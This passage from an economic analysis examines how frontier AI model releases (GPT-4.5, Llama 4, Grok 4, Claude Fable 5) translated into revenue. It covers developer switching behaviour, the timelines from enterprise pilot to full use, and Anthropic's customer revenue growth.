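| GPT-4.1 | $0.06 | 54.6% | $0.10 | $9.26 |

GPT-4.5 solves more problems than GPT-4o, but each solved problem costs about 22 times as much in tokens. Paying to check each attempt narrows the gap, because GPT-4.5 fails less often. If a check cost about $12, both models would cost roughly $36 per solved problem, and if it cost more, GPT-4.5 would be cheaper. For longer jobs that use ten times as many tokens per attempt, a check would have to cost more than about $120 for GPT-4.5 to be cheaper. GPT-4.1 is cheaper and solves more problems than either model.

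Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, calculated that Claude Opus 4.8 can cost less per completed task than lower-priced rivals because customers spend less on repeating failed requests and paying people to check the work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*.

This advantage tends to shrink as cheaper models improve. If two models use the same number of tokens and checking their work costs nothing, a model at twice the price has to finish twice as many tasks to match the other's cost per finished task. That becomes impossible once the cheaper model finishes more than half of the tasks. The expensive model is then worth its price only for jobs that the cheaper one can't do or where a mistake is costly.

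### Llama 4's disputed ranking

Llama 4 counts as a frontier release mainly because of the results Meta advertised. Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which developers could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The public version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

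Developers also found the public model weak at programming. Maverick solved about 16 per cent of a coding test run by Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool Aider. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that GPT-4.5 had scored 45 per cent on the same test and DeepSeek V3 48 per cent. Some critics accused Meta of training on test questions. Meta denied this and blamed early problems at the companies hosting the model. The accusation remains unproven, but the gap between the advertised and released versions made developers wary.

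Even a popular Llama 4 would have earned Meta little directly. Meta gave the weights away, as DeepSeek did with R1. Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with some of the companies that hosted the model, but competition kept prices low. The OpenRouter dataset that covers DeepSeek's models also shows about 4 trillion tokens for all Llama models over the same year. Meta estimated that Maverick would cost at most $0.49 per million tokens to serve. At that rate, the Llama total comes to about $2 million.

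OpenRouter covers only a small part of Llama's use. But even if the true volume were 100 times larger and Meta received a fifth of the money, it would have earned only about $40 million, compared with annual revenue of about $200 billion. Llama 4 is weak evidence about how capability affects revenue, because the released model was less capable than advertised and Meta hardly charged for it.

### Grok 4 and the missing coding agent

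Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI released on 9 July 2025, had stronger independent results. It scored about 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, nearly twice the previous best for a commercial model. Through the API, it cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet, so the price per token was not an obvious obstacle to sales.

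Some businesses tried Grok 4 straight away. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, a letter from the payment-card company's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, tracks the share of American firms on Ramp's platform that pay each developer. In July 2026, xAI's share rose by 0.94 percentage points to 4 per cent, its fastest growth since July 2025. It therefore presumably gained at least as much in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. The share was about 3.1 per cent in June 2026, so that leaves at most 2.1 points for the eleven months from August 2025 to June 2026, or an average of less than 0.2 points a month.

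On those figures, Grok 4 brought a quick burst of customers and then little further growth. By July 2026, more than 43 per cent of firms were paying Anthropic and nearly 40 per cent were paying OpenAI. Spending was even more lopsided, with only 2.2 per cent of Ramp customers' token spending in autumn 2026 going to Grok, according to Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*.

The lack of a product is the best-supported explanation. When Grok 4 launched, xAI had no coding agent to compete with Claude Code and promised a separate coding model for later. Ramp thinks xAI could now repeat Anthropic's rise by combining a coding model with an easy-to-use agent. As an early sign of this, xAI's adoption among firms grew another 0.6 points in September 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* links that growth to the popularity of a product called Grok Bot.

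Distrust probably mattered too. The day before Grok 4's release, the chatbot posted praise of Hitler on X, Musk's social network. A bank would understandably hesitate after that, but no public data distinguishes customers who avoided the model out of distrust from those who had no use for it.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 11 per cent figure

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the hardest case to classify. It scored 12 points above GPT-5 on the ECI and cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026), Anthropic withdrew it on the evening of 12 June, after about three and a half days, because of a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using it. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company cut off every customer to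 comply. Access returned about 18 days later, on 1 July.

In late August, Gizmodo and other outlets reported that businesses were avoiding Fable 5 in favour of cheaper models. The story came from *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* in the Financial Times (Hammond, 2026). Citing Ramp's data from 70,000 companies, Hammond wrote that spending on Fable 5 had levelled off at about 11 per cent of what customers spent on Anthropic's tools.

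Ramp describes the data differently, saying that the figures on Fable 5 come from a tool that some of its customers use to manage their token spending. A card payment to Anthropic would not reveal which model the customer used. Ramp does not say how many firms are in this sample, but notes that they are somewhat more technical than those in its usual sample and that true adoption was probably even lower. In its first month back, Fable 5 made up 6 per cent of the tokens these firms bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of the money they spent on them. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 23 per cent of spending on OpenAI's models.

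Fable 5's share is larger in data from Vercel, which runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5 accounted for 13.2 per cent of all spending on the gateway in July, second only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models together accounted for 65.1 per cent, so Fable 5 made up about a fifth of Anthropic's total there. Vercel counts every token at list price, ignoring discounts, and its customers are mostly building software.

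If Fable 5 accounted for 11 per cent of Anthropic's $65 billion run rate at the end of July, it was bringing in about $7 billion a year, more than OpenAI's whole run rate at the end of 2024. But if customers would otherwise have sent the same tokens to a Claude model at half the price, only about $3.5 billion of that was new revenue. Fable 5 therefore meets the rule's test of low paid use only when compared with what people expected of Anthropic's best model.

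### Price, suspension or data rules?

According to Hammond, analysts and investors mostly blamed Fable 5's price and the fact that older models could already do most of what businesses needed. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, told him that most people don't need to work at the frontier. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* also described firms that had set company-wide defaults to limit the use of frontier models. Those firms told Ramp that standard models still performed very well and cost less.

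At the launch, Anthropic's product executive Dianne Penn recommended the model for customers' most challenging work, according to Fortune (2026). If only a minority of tasks are that hard, the model's 6 per cent share of tokens is weaker evidence that customers rejected it.

The suspension certainly removed 18 days of sales, and Hammond reported that it was the main reason for weaker revenue growth in June. Its lasting effect is harder to judge. In July, daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its level in the first few days, but nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 that month were new to it. New customers must therefore have made up for some of the early ones leaving or using it less. The model would also normally have still been gaining users, so a return to its early level is a modest result.

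Data rules kept some customers away even after access returned. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explained that Anthropic stored all prompts and answers from Fable 5 for 30 days, overriding its agreements with companies to store nothing. JetStream Security warned customers in medicine, finance and law about the policy, and Kharazian told the Financial Times that the rules had held back adoption. Forrester describes the rules as Anthropic's own requirement, and they came with the launch, before the government's order. Hammond, however, wrote that the Trump administration had imposed them.

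Anthropic loosened the policy over the following months. In September, it introduced a system with the privacy of zero retention alongside Fable 5.1, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that in November the company let large customers keep prompts and answers on their own servers. The November change suggests that the September system had not satisfied everyone.

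The success of Claude Opus 5 does not show whether price or data rules mattered more. Anthropic released it on 24 July, and it overtook Fable 5 in business spending within a month. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 and came without data retention. It was also better at many tasks. Price probably mattered most, since it affected every customer while the data rules affected only some, though this is a judgement.

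### Did the capability sell later?

Of the four, only Llama 4 seems to have earned little mainly because it wasn't capable enough. Grok 4 needed a product and a better reputation. GPT-4.5 and Fable 5 could do things that customers valued, but not enough to justify their prices. Price is partly a packaging decision, because a developer can lower it, but GPT-4.5 used so much hardware that OpenAI could hardly have sold it at GPT-4o's price without losing money.

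Three of the four releases soon had a cheaper successor from the same company.

| Release | Cheaper successor | Time between them | Change in price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | 46 days | $75 / $150 to $2 / $8 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast, 19 September 2025 | 72 days | $3 / $15 to $0.20 / $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 45 days | Halved |

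GPT-4.1 replaced only some of GPT-4.5's strengths. It was better at programming, and OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4.5's creativity and writing quality to later models. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some customers thought OpenAI had not kept that promise. One wrote in the same forum thread that GPT-5 could not replace GPT-4.5 for producing text. Those customers could no longer buy the capability they wanted, so GPT-4.5's writing looks more like a miss than a long lag.

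Grok 4 Fast shows that a lower price is not always enough to win customers quickly. xAI claimed that the model performed about as well as Grok 4 at a small fraction of the cost, but the company's share of paying firms grew slowly until the following summer.

Fable 5 is the best example of revenue lagging capability. By 23 August, businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. This was at most eleven weeks after they could first buy similar capability, and a month after they could buy it at half the price. Some of the spending on Opus 5 must have come from customers who were already paying for Opus 4.8, so even its quick success does not show how much Anthropic's total revenue rose.

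## How fast do developers move to a new model?

Developers who buy models through an API often switch at least as quickly as the businesses that adopted Claude Opus 5 within a month. But most switch to a newer model from the same company, and if the price is unchanged, the company earns nothing extra from them until they use more tokens.

### What switching involves

A careful firm tests a new model and adjusts its setup before customers see the results, even though changing the model's name in the code takes only a minute. Suppose a firm uses a model to sort complaints into ten categories, and its software accepts only a one-word answer. A new model may add a sentence of explanation that the software can't read. The firm runs a few hundred old complaints through the new model and, wherever the answers are wrong, rewrites its prompt, the standing instructions it sends with each complaint.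 If the model also looks up orders in a database, the firm checks that those requests still work. The firm may also need new spending limits, because the new model may write longer answers.

Small customers have less reason to test a new model just to save money. If testing takes $4,000 of programmers' time and the new model cuts the bill by 20 per cent, a firm that spends $1,000 a month on its current model needs 20 months to recover the cost. By then the new model will probably be out of date. A firm that spends $100,000 a month recovers the cost in about six days.

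Upgrading to a newer model from the same company is usually easiest, because the account, contract and request format stay the same. A firm that moves to a rival has to set all of these up again. A firm can also add a rival's model for one task and keep the old model for everything else, which takes the same set-up but much less testing.

A routing platform removes most of the set-up involved in moving to a new model, though customers still have to test their own prompts. OpenRouter's customers can reach more than 400 models through one account, according to DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* (2026). They can also name a second model for the platform to use when the first is unavailable. OpenRouter charges 5.5 per cent on the credits that customers buy (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025).

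### How usage changed after releases

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) compares the use of three new models with the use of their likely competitors around each release, based on daily token counts for 296 models collected from OpenRouter's public pages between 11 January and 11 April 2025. Use of all three new models jumped at first and levelled off within a few weeks.

The evidence is thinnest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fradkin's data end 17 days after Google first released it, and for most of that time customers could use only a free version with strict limits. Use of the model was still growing when the data ended, though more slowly than at first.

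Demirer and colleagues extended the analysis to December 2025 and looked at the 20 days before and after each release. The table shows their results for five of the models.

| New model | Release in 2025 | Effect on other models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February | No clear fall |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as many tokens as the new model gained |
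| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March, then a full release in April | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 stopped growing, with no sudden fall |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as many tokens as the new model gained, but kept substantial use |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August | No immediate fall, and total tokens jumped |

Both Claude releases mainly replaced older Claude models. Anthropic sold Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices, so its revenue stayed about the same when developers switched between them and used the same number of tokens. The upgrade may have kept customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, but usage data can't show whether it did.

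Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, looks more like an expansion of the market, because its tokens were in addition to those going to other models. But some of those tokens may have come from people who had been buying models elsewhere and moved to OpenRouter when Flash arrived, or from a large app that joined the platform that week. Fradkin had to assume that neither happened.

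Total tokens on OpenRouter stayed close to their existing upward trend around most model releases. Demirer and colleagues found one clear exception, Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI. xAI gave its models away for part of that year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, so not all of the extra tokens brought in revenue. Despite this jump in tokens, xAI's share of paying firms on Ramp's platform grew only slowly until the following summer.

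How quickly customers moved also depended on what they used the model for. Programmers on OpenRouter moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, as soon as each came out. For trivia and marketing, the most popular model was still an older version in late 2025. Many customers don't seem to need the best model. In December 2025, nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on a benchmark index where the best model scored over 0.7.

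### Half of the peak within a month

Survey figures give a rough estimate for one release. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 per cent of Anthropic users were using Claude 4 Sonnet, according to Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that surveys business customers.

How long Claude 4 Sonnet took to reach half of its peak share depends on how high that peak was. If its share rose steadily for 30 days and peaked at 45 per cent, it reached half of that on day 15. If it kept rising to 60 per cent, it passed the halfway point of 30 per cent on day 20. It would have taken more than a month to reach the halfway point only if the peak was above 90 per cent. Use on OpenRouter usually rose fastest at the start, so one to three weeks is a reasonable estimate.

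It is less clear how quickly developers left the older model. Menlo Ventures reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of Anthropic users fell from 83 to 16 per cent over the same month. Claude 4 Sonnet gained only 45 of those 67 points, and most of the other 22 presumably went to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out three months before Claude 4. If so, part of the fall probably happened before Claude 4's release. Otherwise, most of Menlo's respondents had still not moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months, though OpenRouter customers adopted it almost at once.

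### How many customers change companies?

Menlo Ventures surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies for *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025). Over the previous year, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23 per cent had made no change, and 11 per cent had switched providers. Of those who upgraded or switched, about six in seven stayed with the same provider.

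Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025), so it has an interest in showing that Anthropic is popular and its customers are loyal. The answers also add up to 100 per cent, so it is unclear which answer would fit a firm that kept its old model and added a rival's.

Usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service show that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to about 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most firms with several models still sent over 90 per cent of their usage to one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly trying out the other models. If so, a newly added model would bring its developer little revenue at first, even if many firms added it.

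The Azure data have a large gap, because nearly all the widely used models there came from OpenAI. A firm that bought GPT-4o through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear in these data to use only one model.

Market shares can change a lot even if few customers switch, because new spending can go to different developers. Willison (2024) quoted an earlier Menlo survey in which OpenAI had 34 per cent of the business market and Anthropic had 24 per cent. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that by mid-2025, Menlo put OpenAI's share at 25 per cent and Anthropic's at 32 per cent. Over roughly the same months, businesses' annual spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion.

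New customers and new projects could explain the whole shift in market share without any customer leaving OpenAI. If Menlo's shares measure spending, OpenAI's sales to businesses rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, while Anthropic's rose from about $0.8 billion to $2.7 billion. OpenAI would then have sold about three-quarters more even though its market share fell nine points.

These shares are uncertain. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, put Anthropic's share at 7.3 per cent in September 2025, while Menlo put it at 32 per cent a few months earlier. In Langfuse's data, OpenAI's share fell from 82.7 to 55.3 per cent in eleven months, and Google gained far more than Anthropic. Both sources show OpenAI losing share, but they differ on which company gained most.

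### From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, developers were reportedly leaving Claude Opus 4.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis for Sacra, Asplund (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a new model draws more customers than its maker can serve and some leave for the main rival. He blames the move from Claude on slower service and tighter usage limits.

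His main evidence is the growth of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 1 million weekly users around March to 4 million in April. He does not count how many of these users had stopped using Claude. Some of the growth may also have come before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, because Codex was already catching up with Claude Code. Codex had 5 per cent as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40 per cent in January 2026.

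Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of a mass departure, since its run rate rose by more than half between early April and May. Many developers may have added Codex without giving up Claude, and growth elsewhere may have more than made up for the lost spending of those who left. OpenAI may not have earned much from each new Codex user either, because ChatGPT subscriptions include Codex and existing subscribers could start using it without paying more.

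### Why fast switching can leave total revenue unchanged

Suppose that two AI companies sell tokens at $5 per million. Company A sells 70 billion a month and company B sells 30 billion. Company B then releases a better model.

| What customers do | A's revenue | B's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $350,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Move 40 per cent of all tokens from A to B | $150,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
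| Keep their old work where it is and give B 20 billion tokens of new work | $350,000 | $250,000 | $600,000 |

If 40 per cent of all tokens move from company A to company B at the same price, B's revenue more than doubles and A's falls by more than half, but the industry earns no more than before. Someone who saw only B's figures would mistake its extra $200,000 for new demand. The industry's revenue grows only if customers find new work for the model or pay more for the same work.

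Customers can also move to cheaper models. OpenRouter's daily tokens grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion between January and April 2025, but Fradkin estimates that daily spending grew only from about $85,000 to a little over $200,000. Spending per million tokens fell from about $1.70 to about $0.80. Fradkin used April's prices for the whole period, so price cuts can't explain the fall, which probably came from more use of cheap and free models.

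Price cuts don't seem to increase use enough to raise spending quickly either. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. By their preferred estimate, a host that cut its price by 10 per cent sold about 12 per cent more tokens and so earned about 1 per cent more, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the host's revenue could have fallen slightly. Some of the extra sales must have come from other hosts, so if every host cut its price, total spending would probably fall in the short run. Over several years, lower prices could still make many new uses worthwhile.

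### Customers who stay

Some users keep a model long after newer ones arrive. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used each model and tracked how many kept using it. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using them in the fifth month.

Researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz think these models were the first to do certain jobs well enough, so customers built their software around them and then had little reason to change. They propose using retention as a sign that a model is a real advance. That may be right, but people who try a model when it is new may be heavier users than those who come later, and so more likely to stay with any model. The first users of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, were loyal too.

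Gemini 2.0 Flash had no such group, although its token use grew quickly after release. By December 2025, its share of use on OpenRouter was negligible. A model can expand the market in its first weeks and still bring its developer little lasting revenue.

Someone who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops using the first model but still pays Anthropic. Most of the model changes in Menlo's survey were within the same company, so retention by model understates how long customers stay with a company.

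Customers also don't always choose the model with the higher benchmark score. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73 per cent on a programming test and cost $1.25 per million input tokens, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 per cent and cost $3. Customers of Cline and Roo Code, two coding apps, still used Claude most, with Gemini second. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that the apps worked better with it.

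### Do direct customers move as quickly?

Routing platforms attract the customers who find switching easiest. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, often at young companies. Programming grew from about 11 per cent of its tokens in early 2025 to over half by late that year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and programmers were among the quickest to change models.

OpenRouter was also small compared with the market. Its customers spent $200,000 a day across all models in April 2025, or about $73 million a year, which was less than 4 per cent of Anthropic's run rate at the time. Even if every OpenRouter customer had left Anthropic in a single day, the loss might not have been visible in Anthropic's published run rate.

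The order of events probably applies to direct customers better than the speed does. They too can upgrade to a newer model from the same supplier more easily than they can switch suppliers, and Menlo's survey suggests that most upgrade without switching. But switching may take longer for a large company, which may have to approve a new supplier before it can use that supplier's models.

A contract with a minimum spend weakens the effect on revenue further. Suppose a company has promised Anthropic at least $1 million a year and uses $1.2 million worth of Claude. It then moves 40 per cent of that work to OpenAI at the same price. Its use of Claude falls to $720,000, but it still owes Anthropic $1 million, and it pays OpenAI $480,000. Its total bill rises from $1.2 million to $1.48 million for the same amount of work. The extra $280,000 disappears when the contract ends.

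In *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, 2026), business leaders said their IT teams were refusing long commitments so that they could switch AI providers later. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks wanted to offer staff a choice of models. Amazon expanded access to OpenAI's models on its cloud service that week, so companies that buy Claude there can try a rival without opening a new account.

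Models on OpenRouter turned over so quickly that direct customers could switch much more slowly and still change models fairly often. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again report frequent turnover in a later version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

### When a company retires a model

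AI developers sometimes force customers to move by switching off an old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Software that still calls it stops working, so even customers who prefer the old model have to choose another.

If a company retires an old model in the week it launches a new one, use of the new model jumps even if nobody prefers it. Demirer and colleagues had to assume that such retirements did not distort their results. They note that fewer models had disappeared from OpenRouter than one might expect, which makes the assumption more plausible.

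Forced moves can also reduce revenue. A customer who moved the same work from GPT-4.5 to the far cheaper GPT-4.1 paid OpenAI much less. Customers who have to test a replacement may also test a rival's model.

A model's retirement matters most for customers who would otherwise leave their software alone, such as the 23 per cent in Menlo's survey who made no change in a year. The retirement date may determine when they upgrade, whatever the new model can do. Users of open-weight models have more choice, since another company can keep hosting a model after its developer stops. But another company has to want to host it, and in late 2025 OpenRouter listed 137 open-weight models that each had only one host.

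## How long do companies take to go from pilot to heavy use?

Large companies in a 2025 study took nine months or longer to go from piloting an AI tool to full use. Yet businesses that were already paying Anthropic in mid-2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later. Both figures can be right if companies complete the slowest steps before they spend much and don't have to repeat them to spend more.

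### From the first trial to new ways of working

A company usually begins with a trial, in which a few employees use the model on real or sample work. Employees often start using AI before their employer does. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) found that staff regularly used personal AI accounts for work at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed, while only 40 per cent of companies had bought a subscription. A developer can therefore earn money from a company's staff well before the company approves anything. A better model probably shortens the trial more than any other stage, because it passes the company's tests sooner.

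Security and legal review comes next. Security staff ask where the company's data goes and how long the developer keeps it, and lawyers ask who pays if the model makes a costly mistake. A more capable model doesn't settle those questions and can raise new ones, as Claude Fable 5 did with its 30-day storage of prompts.

Trust in the supplier matters a great deal at the contract stage. Challapally and colleagues heard from one buyer whose company would rather wait for an existing partner to add AI than take a chance on a start-up. A company may open negotiations because a model has improved, but the improvement does not speed up its purchasing process.

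Programmers then connect the model to the company's data. A model can't explain why an order is late unless it can look up the order. Better models help because a coding agent can write some of the connecting software, and a model that follows instructions well needs less customisation. Someone at the company still has to decide which records the model may read.

During the roll-out, the company gives more of its staff access. Sacra reports that Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, a figure that includes any who don't use it. Finally, managers may reorganise the work itself. Sacra gives the example of PwC, which reportedly cut an underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. A better model makes such a change more worthwhile, but people still have to agree on the new procedure and learn it.

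Challapally and colleagues timed longer stretches of this process and give no separate figures for security review, legal review or contract talks.

| Part of the process | Reported time | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a pilot | Days | Customers of several AI start-ups |
| Pilot to full use | 90 days on average | The best performers among mid-sized companies |
| Pilot to full use | Nine months or longer | Companies with revenue above $100 million |
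| Invitation to bid to working system | 2 to 18 months | Large organisations, from public procurement records |

The table probably exaggerates the effect of size, because it compares the fastest mid-sized companies with large companies in general.

People at 52 organisations also rated the obstacles that kept pilots from growing, putting unwillingness to adopt new tools first and doubts about the quality of the model's output second. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, stressed that the failures had less to do with the underlying technology, but the second-place rating suggests that quality mattered too. The interviews took place in the first half of 2025, before the coding agents of that winter. Better models may since have removed some of the doubts about quality, but they are less likely to have changed people's willingness to learn a new tool.

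### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots failed

*The GenAI Divide* is better known for its claim that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It came from NANDA, an MIT project that works on software for AI agents. Fortune (2025) spread the claim in August 2025, reporting that only about 5 per cent of pilot programmes led to rapid revenue growth.

The sample was smaller than Fortune's article indicated. Fortune reported 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. Challapally and colleagues list interviews at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

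The 5 per cent refers to tools that a company builds or buys for one task. Of the organisations in the study, 60 per cent looked into such tools, 20 per cent ran a pilot and 5 per cent put one into successful use. Wiblin points out in a video for the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a quarter of the pilots therefore succeeded, because 80 per cent of the organisations never ran one. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations, about ten ran a pilot and two or three succeeded, so one more success would have raised the 5 per cent figure by about two percentage points.

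The test for success was also strict, requiring users or executives to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Marketing AI Institute quotes another part of the study's methods, which required measurable targets and a return measured six months after the pilot. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are*, noted the study's own warning that six months might be too short for complex systems. Large companies in the study needed nine months or more to reach full use, so many could have failed a six-month test even though their projects were going well.

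General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT did much better. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40 per cent had put one into use, which Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) considers decent success. AI developers sell these tools directly, so the higher success rate is a better guide to their revenue than the 5 per cent.

Wiblin also objects that Challapally and colleagues were developing or selling AI agent software, which their report recommends, and did not disclose this conflict of interest. The pilots may still have gone badly. The study is reasonable evidence that few companies had a custom AI tool in regular use by early 2025, and its timings are plausible, but it cannot support a failure rate for pilots in general.

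### How many companies use AI?

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a much better, nationally representative sample and collects answers every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper that uses the survey, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from mid-December to early May. It was about 22 per cent in July.

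Older figures from the survey are not comparable with newer ones because the question changed in November 2025, from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only to write job advertisements might well answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

The survey also asks firms about their plans. Their answers in the winter of 2025–26 implied that 22 per cent would be using AI within six months, and about that many were. Firms' plans for the first half of 2025 had also been accurate, according to the Federal Reserve. Most new adopters therefore seem to have kept to a timetable they set months earlier, and the models released in the meantime did not noticeably speed them up.

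These percentages don't measure how much a firm uses AI, because a firm counts once whether one employee uses a chatbot or a thousand engineers run agents all day. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the winter figure from 18 to 32 per cent. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

AI adoption is higher among the largest companies, which can afford large bills. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* uses Census data to show that roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI in August 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share had already reached 50 to 60 per cent the previous winter.

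McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37 per cent. A developer gets paid when a customer's employees use the model, whether or not the customer's profit has changed, so the developer's revenue can grow well before customers can measure a benefit.

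Ramp's index tracks payments, so it doesn't depend on what managers remember or how they interpret "using AI". In July 2026, 43 per cent of the firms in the index were paying Anthropic, about twice the share of all American firms that told the Census Bureau they used any AI, so Ramp's customers are evidently not typical. The index also counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm that spends $2 million.

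### How revenue grew twelvefold

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from $1.38 billion to $16.96 billion, mainly because existing customers spent far more. The share of American firms using AI rose by only a few percentage points over the same period.

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 per cent directly measures how much existing customers increased their spending, which was about ninefold in a year. The company's definition, quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), compares July to September 2026 with the same months of 2025. It covers every customer who paid at least $1 in the earlier period, except subscribers to the personal Pro and Max plans. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a far lower figure, with a conservative estimate of 140 per cent and an upper bound of 170 per cent.

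A supplier's revenue can multiply while its number of customers barely changes. For example, a hypothetical supplier starts with 100 approved customers, who each spend $10,000 a quarter.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 existing customers | $10,000 each, $1.0 million in all | $90,000 each, $9.0 million in all |
| 10 new customers | None yet | $30,000 each, $0.3 million in all |
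| Total revenue | $1.0 million | $9.3 million |

The number of customers has risen by 10 per cent and revenue by 830 per cent. If the existing customers had kept their spending flat, the supplier would have needed about 277 new customers at $30,000 each to earn as much.

A few customers can raise average net revenue retention to 900 per cent while the typical customer spends no more than before. If the 100 customers had started with equal spending, and ten had increased theirs 81-fold while the other 90 had not changed theirs, net revenue retention would be 900 per cent. OnlyCFO recommends medians over averages for a similar reason.

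Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much existing customers contributed. If all of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 had come from customers covered by the retention figure, those customers would have paid about $12.4 billion a year later, or 73 per cent of the total. But some of the 2025 revenue came from Pro and Max subscribers, whom the figure doesn't cover. Subscriptions of all kinds made up about 17 per cent of revenue in 2025, and excluding them all reduces the estimate to $10.3 billion, or 61 per cent.

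So between three-fifths and three-quarters of the revenue came from businesses that were already paying a year earlier. New business customers and personal subscribers supplied the rest, at least $4.5 billion in the quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic earned in all of 2025. New customers therefore mattered more to Anthropic than to the imagined supplier.

### More large customers

According to The Indian Express (2026), the number of customers that brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Some of this increase could have come from existing customers, since one that spent $12,000 in one year and $108,000 in the next would have passed the threshold. Customers above that level supplied 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months, an average of about $2.2 million each, according to Sacra.

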